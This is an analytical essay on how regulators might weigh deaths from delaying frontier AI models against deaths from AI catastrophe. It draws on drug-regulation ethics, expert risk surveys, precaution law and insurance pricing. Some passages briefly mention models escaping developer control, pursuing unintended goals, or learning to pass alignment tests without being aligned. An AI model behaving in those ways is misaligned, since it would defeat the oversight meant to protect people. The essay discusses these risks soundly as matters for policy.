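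The murder figures are weak evidence. The law professor Carol Steiker (2005), in *No, Capital Punishment is Not Morally Required*, calls the studies behind them "highly suspect". But the moral argument doesn't depend on them, and it shows that a regulator can't excuse itself by saying that it did nothing.

It may also have implausible implications. Lee notes in *Deontology, Political Morality, and the State* (2011) that a later study attributed 12,545 deaths over ten years to Congress's 1995 repeal of the federal speed limits. If a government kills everyone whom a different policy would have saved, then Congress killed those people, and an absurdly low speed limit might be morally obligatory. Eric Blumenson objects in *Killing in Good Conscience* that the same logic would justify other injustices by the state if they prevented enough harm.

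### Doing harm and allowing it

The philosopher Adam Hosein argues in *Doing, Allowing, and the State* that Sunstein and Vermeule attack the distinction between acting and not acting, when the one that matters is between doing harm and allowing it. A driver skidding towards a pedestrian has to act, by turning the wheel, to avoid killing him. In another case, a rescuer driving to save five people from drowning can reach them only by running over an injured man lying in the road. By stopping, the rescuer would allow the five to drown but would not kill them.

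A government, unlike a passing driver, also has a duty to protect its citizens. Lee thinks this makes the distinction much less reliable for a state. In one of his cases, a prison guard offers to free a woman's five children from a dangerous camp if she shoots a man who murdered her husband and was never tried. Lee suggests that her duty to her children might permit or even require her to shoot him.

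Hosein replies that a duty to protect people is also a reason not to hurt them. A bodyguard must not punch the client or let anyone else do it, so the duty strengthens the reasons against both harming people and allowing them to be harmed. He borrows an example from the legal philosopher Michael Moore, in which a father poisons his son for the insurance money. If the boy's mother had an antidote and withheld it because she had insured him too, both parents should be guilty of murder, yet the father still seems worse.

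That seems right, but it does little to excuse a regulator, because the mother's guilt is enormous even if it is less than the father's. Perhaps an agency with a duty to protect patients may give deaths from delay somewhat less weight than deaths it causes, but it can't ignore them.

Steiker relies on a different distinction, between killing people on purpose and doing something that leads to their deaths. An executioner intends the prisoner to die, but a government that abolishes executions doesn't intend anyone to be murdered. The distinction also fits the German judgment about the hijacked airliner, because the air force would have fired at the passengers' plane. It doesn't help with frontier AI, because an official who permits or delays a model doesn't want anyone to die, whether from the model or from cancer.

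Delay does look worse than a mere failure to help in one respect, because the official forcibly stops other people from helping. Hosein considers a victim who could have fended off an attacker's baseball bat if a third person hadn't tied the victim's hands. The third person shares the blame for the victim's broken legs. Hosein answers that a state may stop people from enforcing their own rights, without wronging anyone, if doing so makes everybody safer. This answer works well for a ban on private revenge, but it is much harder to argue that a dying patient is safer without the only drug left to try.

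### The drug regulator's two mistakes

A drug regulator can approve a drug that kills people, or hold back one that would have saved lives. People can usually identify the victims of the first mistake. Thalidomide, a sedative, left thousands of children with severe birth defects around 1960, and their photographs helped to change drug laws. When a regulator makes the second mistake, patients die of a disease they already had, and their families may never hear of the drug. An official who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to demand too much testing.

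The philosopher Jessica Flanigan makes deaths from delay easier to see in *Responsibility and Regulation*, a chapter of her 2017 book *Pharmaceutical Freedom*. She argues that whenever a company or agency announces that a new drug will save thousands of years of life annually, it concedes that patients lost thousands of years of life while the drug awaited approval. This argument is slightly too simple, because testing was part of how people learned that the drug worked. Many other drugs fail their trials, and patients are better off without them.

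Patients waiting for a drug do sometimes get noticed. RealClearMarkets' *The FDA's Vinay Prasad Is a Potentially Fatal Barrier* (2025) recounts how a Wall Street Journal editor called Prasad, a senior official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), "a one-man death panel". Campaigning against a delay is easiest when patients can name the drug they want. People waiting for a drug that a delayed AI model might discover can't do that. But a regulator whose tests prevented an AI catastrophe wouldn't get much credit either, since nobody could identify the people it had saved.

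The law also affects how visible a drug's victims are. Public Citizen, a campaign group that wants strict drug regulation, objected that federal bills to widen access to unapproved drugs would stop the FDA from scrutinising injuries and deaths among patients who took them. The dangers of wider access would then be harder to see than its benefits.

Estimates of deaths from slow approval are rough because they rely on guesses about who would have taken the drug and how long they would have lived. Cato Unbound's *Tear Up the Permission Slip* (2017) puts the average time to approve a drug at 14 years and says that thousands of Americans suffer and die each year while treatments await approval. More careful evidence comes from studying the effects of a 1992 law that let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that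 the faster reviews had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs companies later withdrew for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most about 56,000.

This is good evidence that the FDA had been too slow at reading applications. It is much weaker evidence on whether to shorten the trials, which take longer and produce the information that reviewers read. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a regulator with too few staff to review a company's test results promptly. Hiring more staff would save time without making anyone less safe.

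### The patients who went to court

Abigail Burroughs died of head and neck cancer in 2001, aged 21. Her oncologist had suggested an unapproved drug, cetuximab, but it was available only in trials for colon cancer. The FDA approved it for head and neck cancer in 2006. By then a group named after her, the Abigail Alliance, was suing the agency, arguing that its restrictions "amount to a death sentence" for terminally ill patients.

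The Alliance wanted these patients to have access to drugs that had passed only the first phase of human trials, which usually involves 20 to 80 people. Two of three appeals judges in Washington agreed in 2006 that the constitution protected a right to such access. The full court reversed them by eight votes to two in *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. Eschenbach* (2007). The majority found that Americans had no tradition of access to drugs not yet shown to be safe, and the dissenters accused it of "a stunning misunderstanding of the stakes".

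One of the Alliance's arguments was very close to the claim that regulators kill. Under American common law, a person who deliberately stops someone from giving another person necessary aid can be liable for the harm. The court answered that this rule didn't apply because nobody had shown that the drugs were safe, let alone necessary to prolong life. The FDA had pointed out that most experimental cancer drugs can be lethally toxic. The judges' objection was that nobody knew whether the drugs would save patients, which leaves open whether blocking a known rescue does harm.

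The court left the balance between speed and safety to "the democratic branches", where patients had more success. According to the Goldwater Institute, which campaigned for "right to try" laws, 41 states passed them, and a federal one followed in 2018.

Flanigan thinks the FDA does kill people like Burroughs. In her example, six dying patients ask Mark for an untested drug that is expected to kill one of them and cure another. The drug would kill Patty and cure Peter, but an official, Gloria, delays Mark, and all six die of their disease. Flanigan says Gloria kills Peter, whereas Mark would not have wronged Patty, because she had agreed to the risk. She argues that patients can consent to a dangerous drug but not to a regulation that keeps it from them. She compares Gloria to a government that causes a famine by seizing and rationing food.

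*Don't Let Medical Autonomy Become Abandonment* (2017), a reply in Cato Unbound, casts doubt on whether a reputable company would sell drugs without a system of approval. If that doubt is right, Mark might never have set out, and abolishing the FDA's power wouldn't give patients what Flanigan expects.

Flanigan's argument also depends on consent, so it is hard to apply to frontier AI. Suppose Mark's drug gave off a gas that might kill everyone else in the hospital. Peter could still complain of being kept from a cure, but Gloria would be protecting people who had not consented to the risk. An official who delays a model that might kill everyone is in Gloria's position. Her argument would apply much better to a model that endangered only those who chose to use it.

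### Deaths from the cost of rules

A regulation might also cost lives without delaying any medicine, by making people poorer. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Important question* applies this idea to AI. The institute is a Washington think tank that campaigns against regulation, and it was responding to a draft White House memo on how federal agencies should manage the AI they use. It reasons that people with less money may give up things that protect them, such as healthier living or a home security system. It assumes one extra death for every $75 million of lost income. For a rule that costs $1 billion, the sum is:

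$1 billion ÷ $75 million = about 13 deaths

In the institute's example, the rule also saves 50 lives five years later, for a net gain of 37 lives. The institute assumes that people would have invested three-quarters of the money at 7% a year, and that the loss needed to cause a death grows by 2% a year. It concludes that after about ten years the rule will have caused as many deaths as it prevented. But on those assumptions, the lost income would account for about 19 deaths after ten years, and it would take a little over 30 years to reach 50. The example also ignores whatever the 50 survivors earn and invest.

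The $75 million figure is the bigger uncertainty, and the institute itself says that estimates vary. Richer people live longer on average, but partly because illness stops people from earning and because education improves both income and health. Studies that try to isolate the effect of money often find a smaller effect. The economist Christopher Ruhm reported in 2000 that American death rates tended to fall during recessions. In 2016 David Cesarini and colleagues found that winning large sums in Swedish lotteries had no clear effect on how long people lived. These findings make it risky to count every $75 million of cost as a death, though they don't show that lasting poverty is harmless.

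The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling and the economist Frank Ackerman have long disputed claims that regulations kill people by costing money. One difficulty with these claims is that money spent on compliance is usually somebody else's income. Who pays also matters, since a loss to wealthy shareholders is unlikely to shorten many lives, but one that puts poor people out of work might.

Even if the institute's figure is right, it is a weak argument against safety rules. A rule that barely passes a cost-benefit test that values a life at EPA's $10.7 million would cause one death for every seven it prevented. Officials also shouldn't add the 13 deaths to the $1 billion, because that would count the same loss twice. The $1 billion already includes the money people would have spent on safety. The testing programme discussed earlier, which costs $10 billion a year, would cause about 133 deaths annually.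 It would still save lives overall if it lowered the yearly chance of human extinction by more than 1 in 60 million.

The method is most damaging to rules that aren't meant to save lives, and the institute says many AI regulations aren't. But a rule against discrimination by hiring software, for example, has other benefits that a count of deaths leaves out.

### Blaming the disease or the regulator

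Readers of Bostrom's paper argued online about who is to blame when people die waiting for a cure. One, who wanted faster development, said that if they died of cancer because someone had delayed a cure, that person would have harmed them. An opponent answered that people sue a factory whose pollution gave them cancer, but not a scientist who retires a year before finding a cure or an agency that refuses a grant.

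The first reader thought a compulsory pause was more like holding a gun to a surgeon's head. The opponent agreed that the surgeon's patient would be harmed, but didn't think force explained why. The opponent argued that forcing a scientist to retire wrongs the scientist, but that the people whom future discoveries might have cured have no right to that work. By the end, the opponent accepted that someone who dies of cancer is harmed, but blamed the disease. The opponent was willing to say that regulation can lead to more deaths, but still objected to calling it harmful, because that would mean slowing AI needs more justification than leaving it alone.

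Delaying the release of an AI model is usually more like interrupting a scientist who might discover something than interrupting a surgeon in the middle of an operation that works. Withdrawing a model that hospitals already use to treat people is much closer to interrupting the surgeon, and a regulator needs a stronger reason to do it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith objects in *Shouldn’t it matter to the victim?* that the difference between doing harm and allowing it doesn't matter, in the right way, to the people who might suffer the harm. A woman who could die of either cancer or an AI disaster would want whichever policy gave her the best chance of living. This is a powerful reason to count the deaths equally when the same people face both dangers, but a weaker one when some people bear the risk and others get the cure, as with Waisman's fishers.

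### An official who can permit or delay

When an official has the power to license a model, the distinction between acts and omissions doesn't favour either approving it or holding it back, because neither choice amounts to doing nothing. If the state approves the model, it shares responsibility for the danger, as the German court held about nuclear plants, and if it refuses, it is using force to keep the model from people who might need it. The distinction between doing and allowing gives some support to caution, because a released model may kill people who would otherwise have been safe, while the patients it might help are already ill.

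How much this matters depends on whether the official is considering a ban or a delay. Suppose the hypothetical drug would save its 200,000 people at a rate of 20,000 a year, and the model still has a one-in-ten chance of leading to it. A six-month delay then costs:

10,000 × 0.1 = 1,000 expected deaths

If all deaths count equally, six months of testing is worthwhile when it prevents more than an eighth of the 8,000 deaths expected from the model. Counting deaths from AI double lowers that threshold to a sixteenth, and counting deaths from delay double raises it to a quarter. The moral disagreement therefore changes how effective the tests must be, but an official who expects them to halve the danger should order them on any of these views. Whether to impose a ban, which would lose all 20,000 lives, depends on the weights.

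A delay might also slow safety work. The Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026) argues that more capable models would give researchers better tools for testing safeguards and finding vulnerabilities. That would be a reason to let safety researchers use a model during the delay, rather than to release it to everyone.

The FDA can let patients with life-threatening diseases and no good alternative take a drug that is still in trials. An AI regulator could likewise give medical researchers supervised access to a model before its general release, so that fewer patients would be harmed by the delay for testing. This would help if the main danger came from malicious users, but it would do little about a model that might escape its developer's control, because such a model could be dangerous in a laboratory too.

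## Whether the probabilities are good enough to use

The case for six months of testing started from 8,000 expected deaths, a total that depends on a one-in-a-million probability Häggström chose as an illustration. An official making an actual decision needs an actual estimate. Experts have published several, but the estimates differ so much that one official could cite them to justify releasing a model and another to justify banning it.

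### What the experts estimate

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their answers. For each kind of risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to September 2030. They did this once assuming that nobody takes new precautions against AI risks, and once assuming that governments and organisations take practical, cost-effective ones.

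| Risk | Average probability of catastrophe, no new precautions | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing the wrong goals | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new precautions, 18 of the 24 risks in the survey had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With precautions, all 24 still had at least a 5% chance.

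These figures are probabilities of a catastrophe, which could be more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. They don't measure the probability of mass death alone. At EPA's figure, a million deaths equal a loss of $10.7 trillion, 107 times the financial threshold. An expert who expected a ruinous cyberattack that killed nobody could give a high probability of catastrophe, and the survey doesn't separate that answer from a forecast of a million deaths.

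The probabilities of the 18 risks also can't be added together, because one disaster might count under several risks. Saeri and his co-authors didn't ask how likely at least one catastrophe was. They acknowledge that their experts specialise in AI risk rather than forecasting, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried.

An earlier forecasting tournament asked about deaths more directly. In 2022, over 200 people spent four months estimating the chances of various disasters. Some were experts in the subject and others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* reports both groups' estimates and converts the superforecasters' estimates into expected deaths. The table shows expected deaths for both groups, using today's population of 8 billion.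 Extinction here means fewer than 5,000 people are left.

| What AI does | Superforecasters | Expected deaths | Experts | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kills over 10% of people by 2030 | 0.01% | 80,000 | 0.35% | 2.8 million |
| Kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2.13% | 17 million | 12% | 96 million |
| Causes extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 8,000 | 0.02% | 1.6 million |
| Causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 30 million | 3% | 240 million |

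The totals for killing over 10% of people are minimums, since they assume that exactly a tenth of humanity dies.

The superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2030 at one in a million, the same as Häggström's figure. The experts put it 200 times as high. For extinction by 2100, the two groups' estimates differ by a factor of only about eight, so they disagree most about the next few years, which matter most to an official deciding whether to allow a model now.

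The Delphi survey widens the range further. If every catastrophe from dangerous capabilities killed exactly a million people, a 21.5% chance would mean 215,000 expected deaths. The total would be 172 million if each killed a tenth of humanity, as in the tournament, and zero if each caused only financial losses. Saeri and colleagues point out that the tournament used a much higher threshold for a catastrophe, which makes the two sets of probabilities hard to compare.

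None of these forecasts is about a single model. An official needs to know how much one decision would change the risk. The decision could change it very little if a rival would release a similar model a month later. The tournament forecasts also date from 2022, and AI has changed a great deal since then.

Some decisions are the same whether the superforecasters or the experts are right. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth* uses the superforecasters' estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050, 0.73%, and calculates that removing a hundredth of that risk is worth up to $8.4 billion to the United States. On the experts' estimate of 5%, the same reduction would be worth about $58 billion. The AI part of Shulman and Thornley's package costs at most $10 billion, so it would pay for itself by removing about 1.2% of the risk on the lower estimate, or 0.2% on the higher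 one. An official could reasonably approve that spending without settling the disagreement. Forbidding a model that might save lives is a harder decision, and it can depend on which estimate the official believes.

### What a developer's own report can rule out

A developer knows more about its model than any survey panel does, so an official might ask it for an estimate instead. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) expresses many of its conclusions in words rather than numbers. It calls unknown severe and pervasive misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) "very unlikely", and says catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

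An official can't calculate expected deaths from those words alone. Suppose "very unlikely" means a 5% chance of misalignment and "somewhat likely" means a 60% chance that the company contains it. The chance of uncontained misalignment is then 5% × 40%, or 2%. If "very unlikely" means 0.1% instead, the chance is 0.04%. For a disaster that kills a million people, the first reading gives up to 20,000 expected deaths and the second up to 400.

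METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, reviewed this part of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low as of July. Their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough to do that much harm, rather than that Anthropic had trained them well or could contain them. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

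That makes the finding much less useful for the next model. The reassurance depends on limited abilities, so an official can't apply it to a more capable release. The reviewers also worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), used much more of the company's private data to examine the danger that AI would speed up AI research itself. It again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

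More access may not be enough. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but training may only have taught the models to do well on the tests. She thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months.

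### Acting before anyone has proof

European officials don't have to wait for a reliable probability before they act. The EU's treaties base its environmental policy on the precautionary principle without defining it, and the EU courts have extended the principle to health. In a 1998 case about the ban on British beef exports during the mad cow disease crisis, the Court of Justice held that EU institutions may protect people from a risk before it is fully clear whether the risk is real and how serious it is.

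*Artegodan v Commission* (2002) concerned appetite suppressants that the European Commission had ordered off the market. The Court of First Instance described precaution as a general principle of EU law. The principle requires authorities to take appropriate measures against specific potential risks to health, safety and the environment, and to put those interests ahead of economic ones.

The drug companies nevertheless won. The court found that the Commission had no power to order the withdrawal. It also found that medical opinion about how to judge such drugs had changed, but that the Commission had no new data about the drugs themselves. The Court of Justice later upheld the result solely because the Commission lacked the power.

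*Artegodan* gives health priority over economic interests, so it would help an official choose between 8,000 expected deaths and $90 billion of extra income. It doesn't help with the choice between those deaths and the 20,000 that a drug would prevent, because there are lives on both sides and the ruling doesn't give people whom AI might kill priority over people who are already ill.

The court also said that a company that wants to sell a new medicine must show that it is safe and effective, and that an authority that wants to withdraw one must produce solid evidence that raises reasonable doubt, though it need not resolve the scientific uncertainty. If an AI regulator did the same, the burden of proof would fall on the developer before release and on the regulator afterwards. Häggström similarly wants developers to show convincingly that a model's risk is small before they deploy it.

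If Cotra is right about the state of the science, no developer can meet a strict burden of proof today, so imposing one would amount to a ban. A regulator that didn't intend a ban would have to say what evidence short of proof it would accept.

Under EU law, officials may act as a precaution only if the available scientific evidence supports the concern, though it need not prove it. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the Court of First Instance upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed but said that a purely hypothetical risk is not enough. In its 2000 guidance, the Commission tells officials to examine the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting. EU officials can therefore take precautions and still weigh benefits against harms, provided they don't let economic interests override health.

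Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that precaution is a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges every state to regulate the risk that AI causes human extinction. They start from the observation that experts disagree on the probability but generally accept that it isn't zero.

A nonzero probability of catastrophe is too weak a test. Häggström points out that even crossing a street has some chance of setting off a global catastrophe, much as wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start the First World War. The test in *Pfizer* is better because it relies on scientific evidence, which can support a concern about AI without supporting one about crossing a street.

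### Choosing the least bad worst case

Cass Sunstein has long argued that the broad form of the precautionary principle is useless, because every policy carries risks and the principle therefore rules out every policy. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he defends a narrower version. When a catastrophe is possible and regulators can't assign it a probability, they may choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule decision theorists call maximin. He also wants regulators to consider what the precautions cost and what dangers they create, rather than apply the rule mechanically.

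Following the rule can lead to a different decision than comparing expected deaths. Suppose six months of tests would halve the danger of the model discussed earlier, which might lead to a drug that saves 200,000 people. If the model does lead to the drug, 10,000 patients will die during the delay. The table shows the number of deaths in each case.

| Policy | The model would kill everyone (1 in 1,000,000) | The model would lead to the drug (1 in 10) | Neither | Expected deaths | Worst case |
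|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 8 billion | 0 | 200,000 | 188,000 | 8 billion |
| Test for six months | 8 billion if the tests miss the danger, otherwise 200,000 | 10,000 | 200,000 | 185,000 | 8 billion |
| Forbid | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |

An official who minimises expected deaths will test the model, while one who wants the least bad worst case will forbid it. The second official will also see no difference between testing the model and releasing it at once, because either could kill everyone. This is a serious defect in the second official's rule, because making a catastrophe less likely has no value under it unless the official can make the catastrophe impossible.

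But the official may not need an exact probability to use expected deaths. On these figures, testing is the best policy if the chance that the model kills everyone is between about 1 in 4 million and 1 in 210,000. The official should release the model if the chance is lower than that and forbid it if the chance is higher. An official who was confident that the risk fell within the range could order the tests without a more precise estimate. However, the top of the range is only 19 times the bottom, while the tournament's two estimates of extinction by 2030 differed by a factor of 200.

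Sunstein's rule is meant for officials who can't narrow the probability down even that far. The economist Frank Knight distinguished such uncertainty from risk, where the odds are known. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that frontier AI is worse than Knight's case, because nobody can list all the things that might go wrong. That makes it hard to identify the worst outcome of some policies. This problem matters less for extinction, since we know what the outcome would be even if we can't say how it would happen.

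### When delay could be the catastrophe

The table assumes that nothing terrible happens if the official forbids the model. Scott Aaronson, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, gives about a 2% chance that the race to build AI will play a central part in human extinction, and a similar or higher chance that it will play a central part in saving humanity. A capable model might, for example, help stop an engineered pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone. If so, forbidding it also has a worst case of 8 billion deaths, and Sunstein's rule no longer favours any of the three policies.

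Sunstein makes the same objection to the broad precautionary principle. A regulator could not avoid it by considering only catastrophes that have some scientific support, because engineered pandemics have plenty of support. The regulator would still have to estimate how likely this model is to stop such a pandemic. That chance and the chance that a single model ends the world are both probably very small.

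Another answer is that a regulator can end a delay at any time, whereas nobody can reverse an extinction or recall a model that people have copied onto their own computers. This is a good reason to prefer a short delay to an immediate release when the two look equally dangerous. But patients who die during the delay can't be brought back either, so the reason isn't decisive. It also weakens as the delay gets longer and hardly applies to a permanent ban.

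A rule based only on the worst case also has trouble with tiny probabilities, because a one-in-10³⁰ chance that a model kills everyone has the same worst case as a 10% chance. Multiplying deaths by probability doesn't fully solve this if future people count, since there could be so many of them that even a tiny chance produces a large expected loss. An official could sensibly ignore risks below some limit, as the German court did when it said that everyone has to live with some residual risk.

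The published estimates for AI as a whole are not tiny. Even the superforecasters gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and governments regulate much smaller risks of death than that. The estimate for a single model might well be tiny, but an official who ignored every tiny risk could overlook a large total.

### A 2% limit and 35 releases

The risk a person would accept can be mistaken for the risk they predict. Aaronson's "Faust parameter" is the chance of extinction he might accept in return for advanced AI that could answer humanity's greatest questions. He put it at 2%, and some readers mistook this for his forecast of the danger, which happens to be about the same.

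A 2% chance of killing everyone alive means 160 million expected deaths. Few people would accept that to satisfy their curiosity, though Häggström reports that Aaronson also gives the reason that AI might save us from other dangers. Bostrom's calculations, in which the benefit is longer lives, would allow a far higher risk.

Häggström's warning against applying such a limit separately to every model matters even more at 2% than at one in a million. After a few dozen releases, he points out, humanity would more probably be extinct than alive. The chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98ⁿ, so after 35 it is:

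0.98³⁵ = about 0.493

The chance of catastrophe has then reached about 50.7%, having been just below one half after 34.

This calculation assumes that each release carries a 2% risk regardless of how earlier ones turned out, but the releases may not be independent. Suppose there is a 2% chance that one widely used training method produces murderous models and a 98% chance that it is harmless. If any danger would appear in the first model, 35 releases would carry the same 2% risk as one. If instead no two of the 35 releases could both prove dangerous, the total risk would be 70%. The risk per release may also rise as models become more capable.

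Whichever assumption is right, a public regulator should limit the total risk from all releases. To keep the combined risk of 35 independent releases to 2%, it could allow each one a risk of only about 1 in 1,700. It would also have to decide how to divide the allowed risk between companies, and whether the first to apply may use most of it. A company judging its own model has no reason to consider either question.

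### Asking insurers to price a disaster

Insurers estimate the cost of events that haven't happened yet, and they lose money if they are wrong. *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) suggests that the American government use insurers' skills on frontier AI, as it already does on terrorism.

After the attacks of September 2001, Congress set up a programme in which the government shares the largest terrorism losses with private insurers. Every year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers to estimate the claims and how much they and the government would each pay. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane full of fuel into data centres in Virginia, while malware takes down a large cloud provider. The Treasury specifies where the plane crashes and how soon the cloud service returns.

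All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% respond. The terrorism programme costs between $4 million and $7 million a year. One modelled attack on nuclear power plants caused more than $240 billion in losses. An AI version might describe a biological attack in which an AI model helped the attackers, or an AI model that disabled a country's payment system.

This would give officials better figures for damage, but the Treasury asks insurers what an attack would cost if it happened, not how likely it is. Officials couldn't use the answers to choose between a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a $240 billion disaster, which is an expected loss of $240 million a year, and a 1-in-100,000 chance, which is an expected loss of only $2.4 million.

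*Dark Speculation* proposes a fuller version in which insurers estimate probabilities too. One group would invent detailed disaster scenarios, and a separate group of underwriters would judge how likely and how costly each one was. The two groups would repeat the exercise to cover more and more of the possible disasters. Carpenter and colleagues expect this to restrain both complacency and panic, but admit that it can't eliminate uncertainty about dangers nobody has imagined.

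Keeping the two groups apart is sensible, since people who have worked hard on a frightening story may be inclined to believe it. But the underwriters would still have no record of AI catastrophes to work from. Psychologists have also found that adding detail can make a story seem more likely, even though each added detail makes it less likely. The underwriters' probabilities might look more official than those from the Delphi survey but be much the same.

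Insurers often lack confidence in their ability to cover large AI losses, partly because they have no reliable data, according to EconoFact. Several, including AIG, have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Anthropic warned investors before its share sale that a catastrophic AI incident could cost more than insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

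Investors might supply the missing probabilities. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* discusses catastrophe bonds, which pay a high rate of interest, but investors lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. If investors accepted an extra 3% a year to hold a bond that would become worthless in an AI disaster, they would presumably think the yearly chance of that disaster was no more than about 3%. Unlike a survey estimate, this one would come from people with their own money at risk.

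Neither insurers nor investors can price extinction, and insurers would also undercount deaths in smaller disasters. An insurer estimates what it would have to pay, so victims who aren't covered by their own policy or an employer's may add nothing to its total. Officials would have to ask separately for the number of deaths.

Officials could defend the damage figures for disasters that most people survive, and those figures may be enough for a break-even analysis. Suppose insurers estimate that an AI-assisted attack would cause $240 billion in losses, and a testing rule would cost $100 million a year. The rule pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of the attack by at least 1 in 2,400. In court, an official would have trouble claiming to know the chance of such an attack, but could reasonably argue that testing would lower it by that much if the engineers who run the tests agreed.
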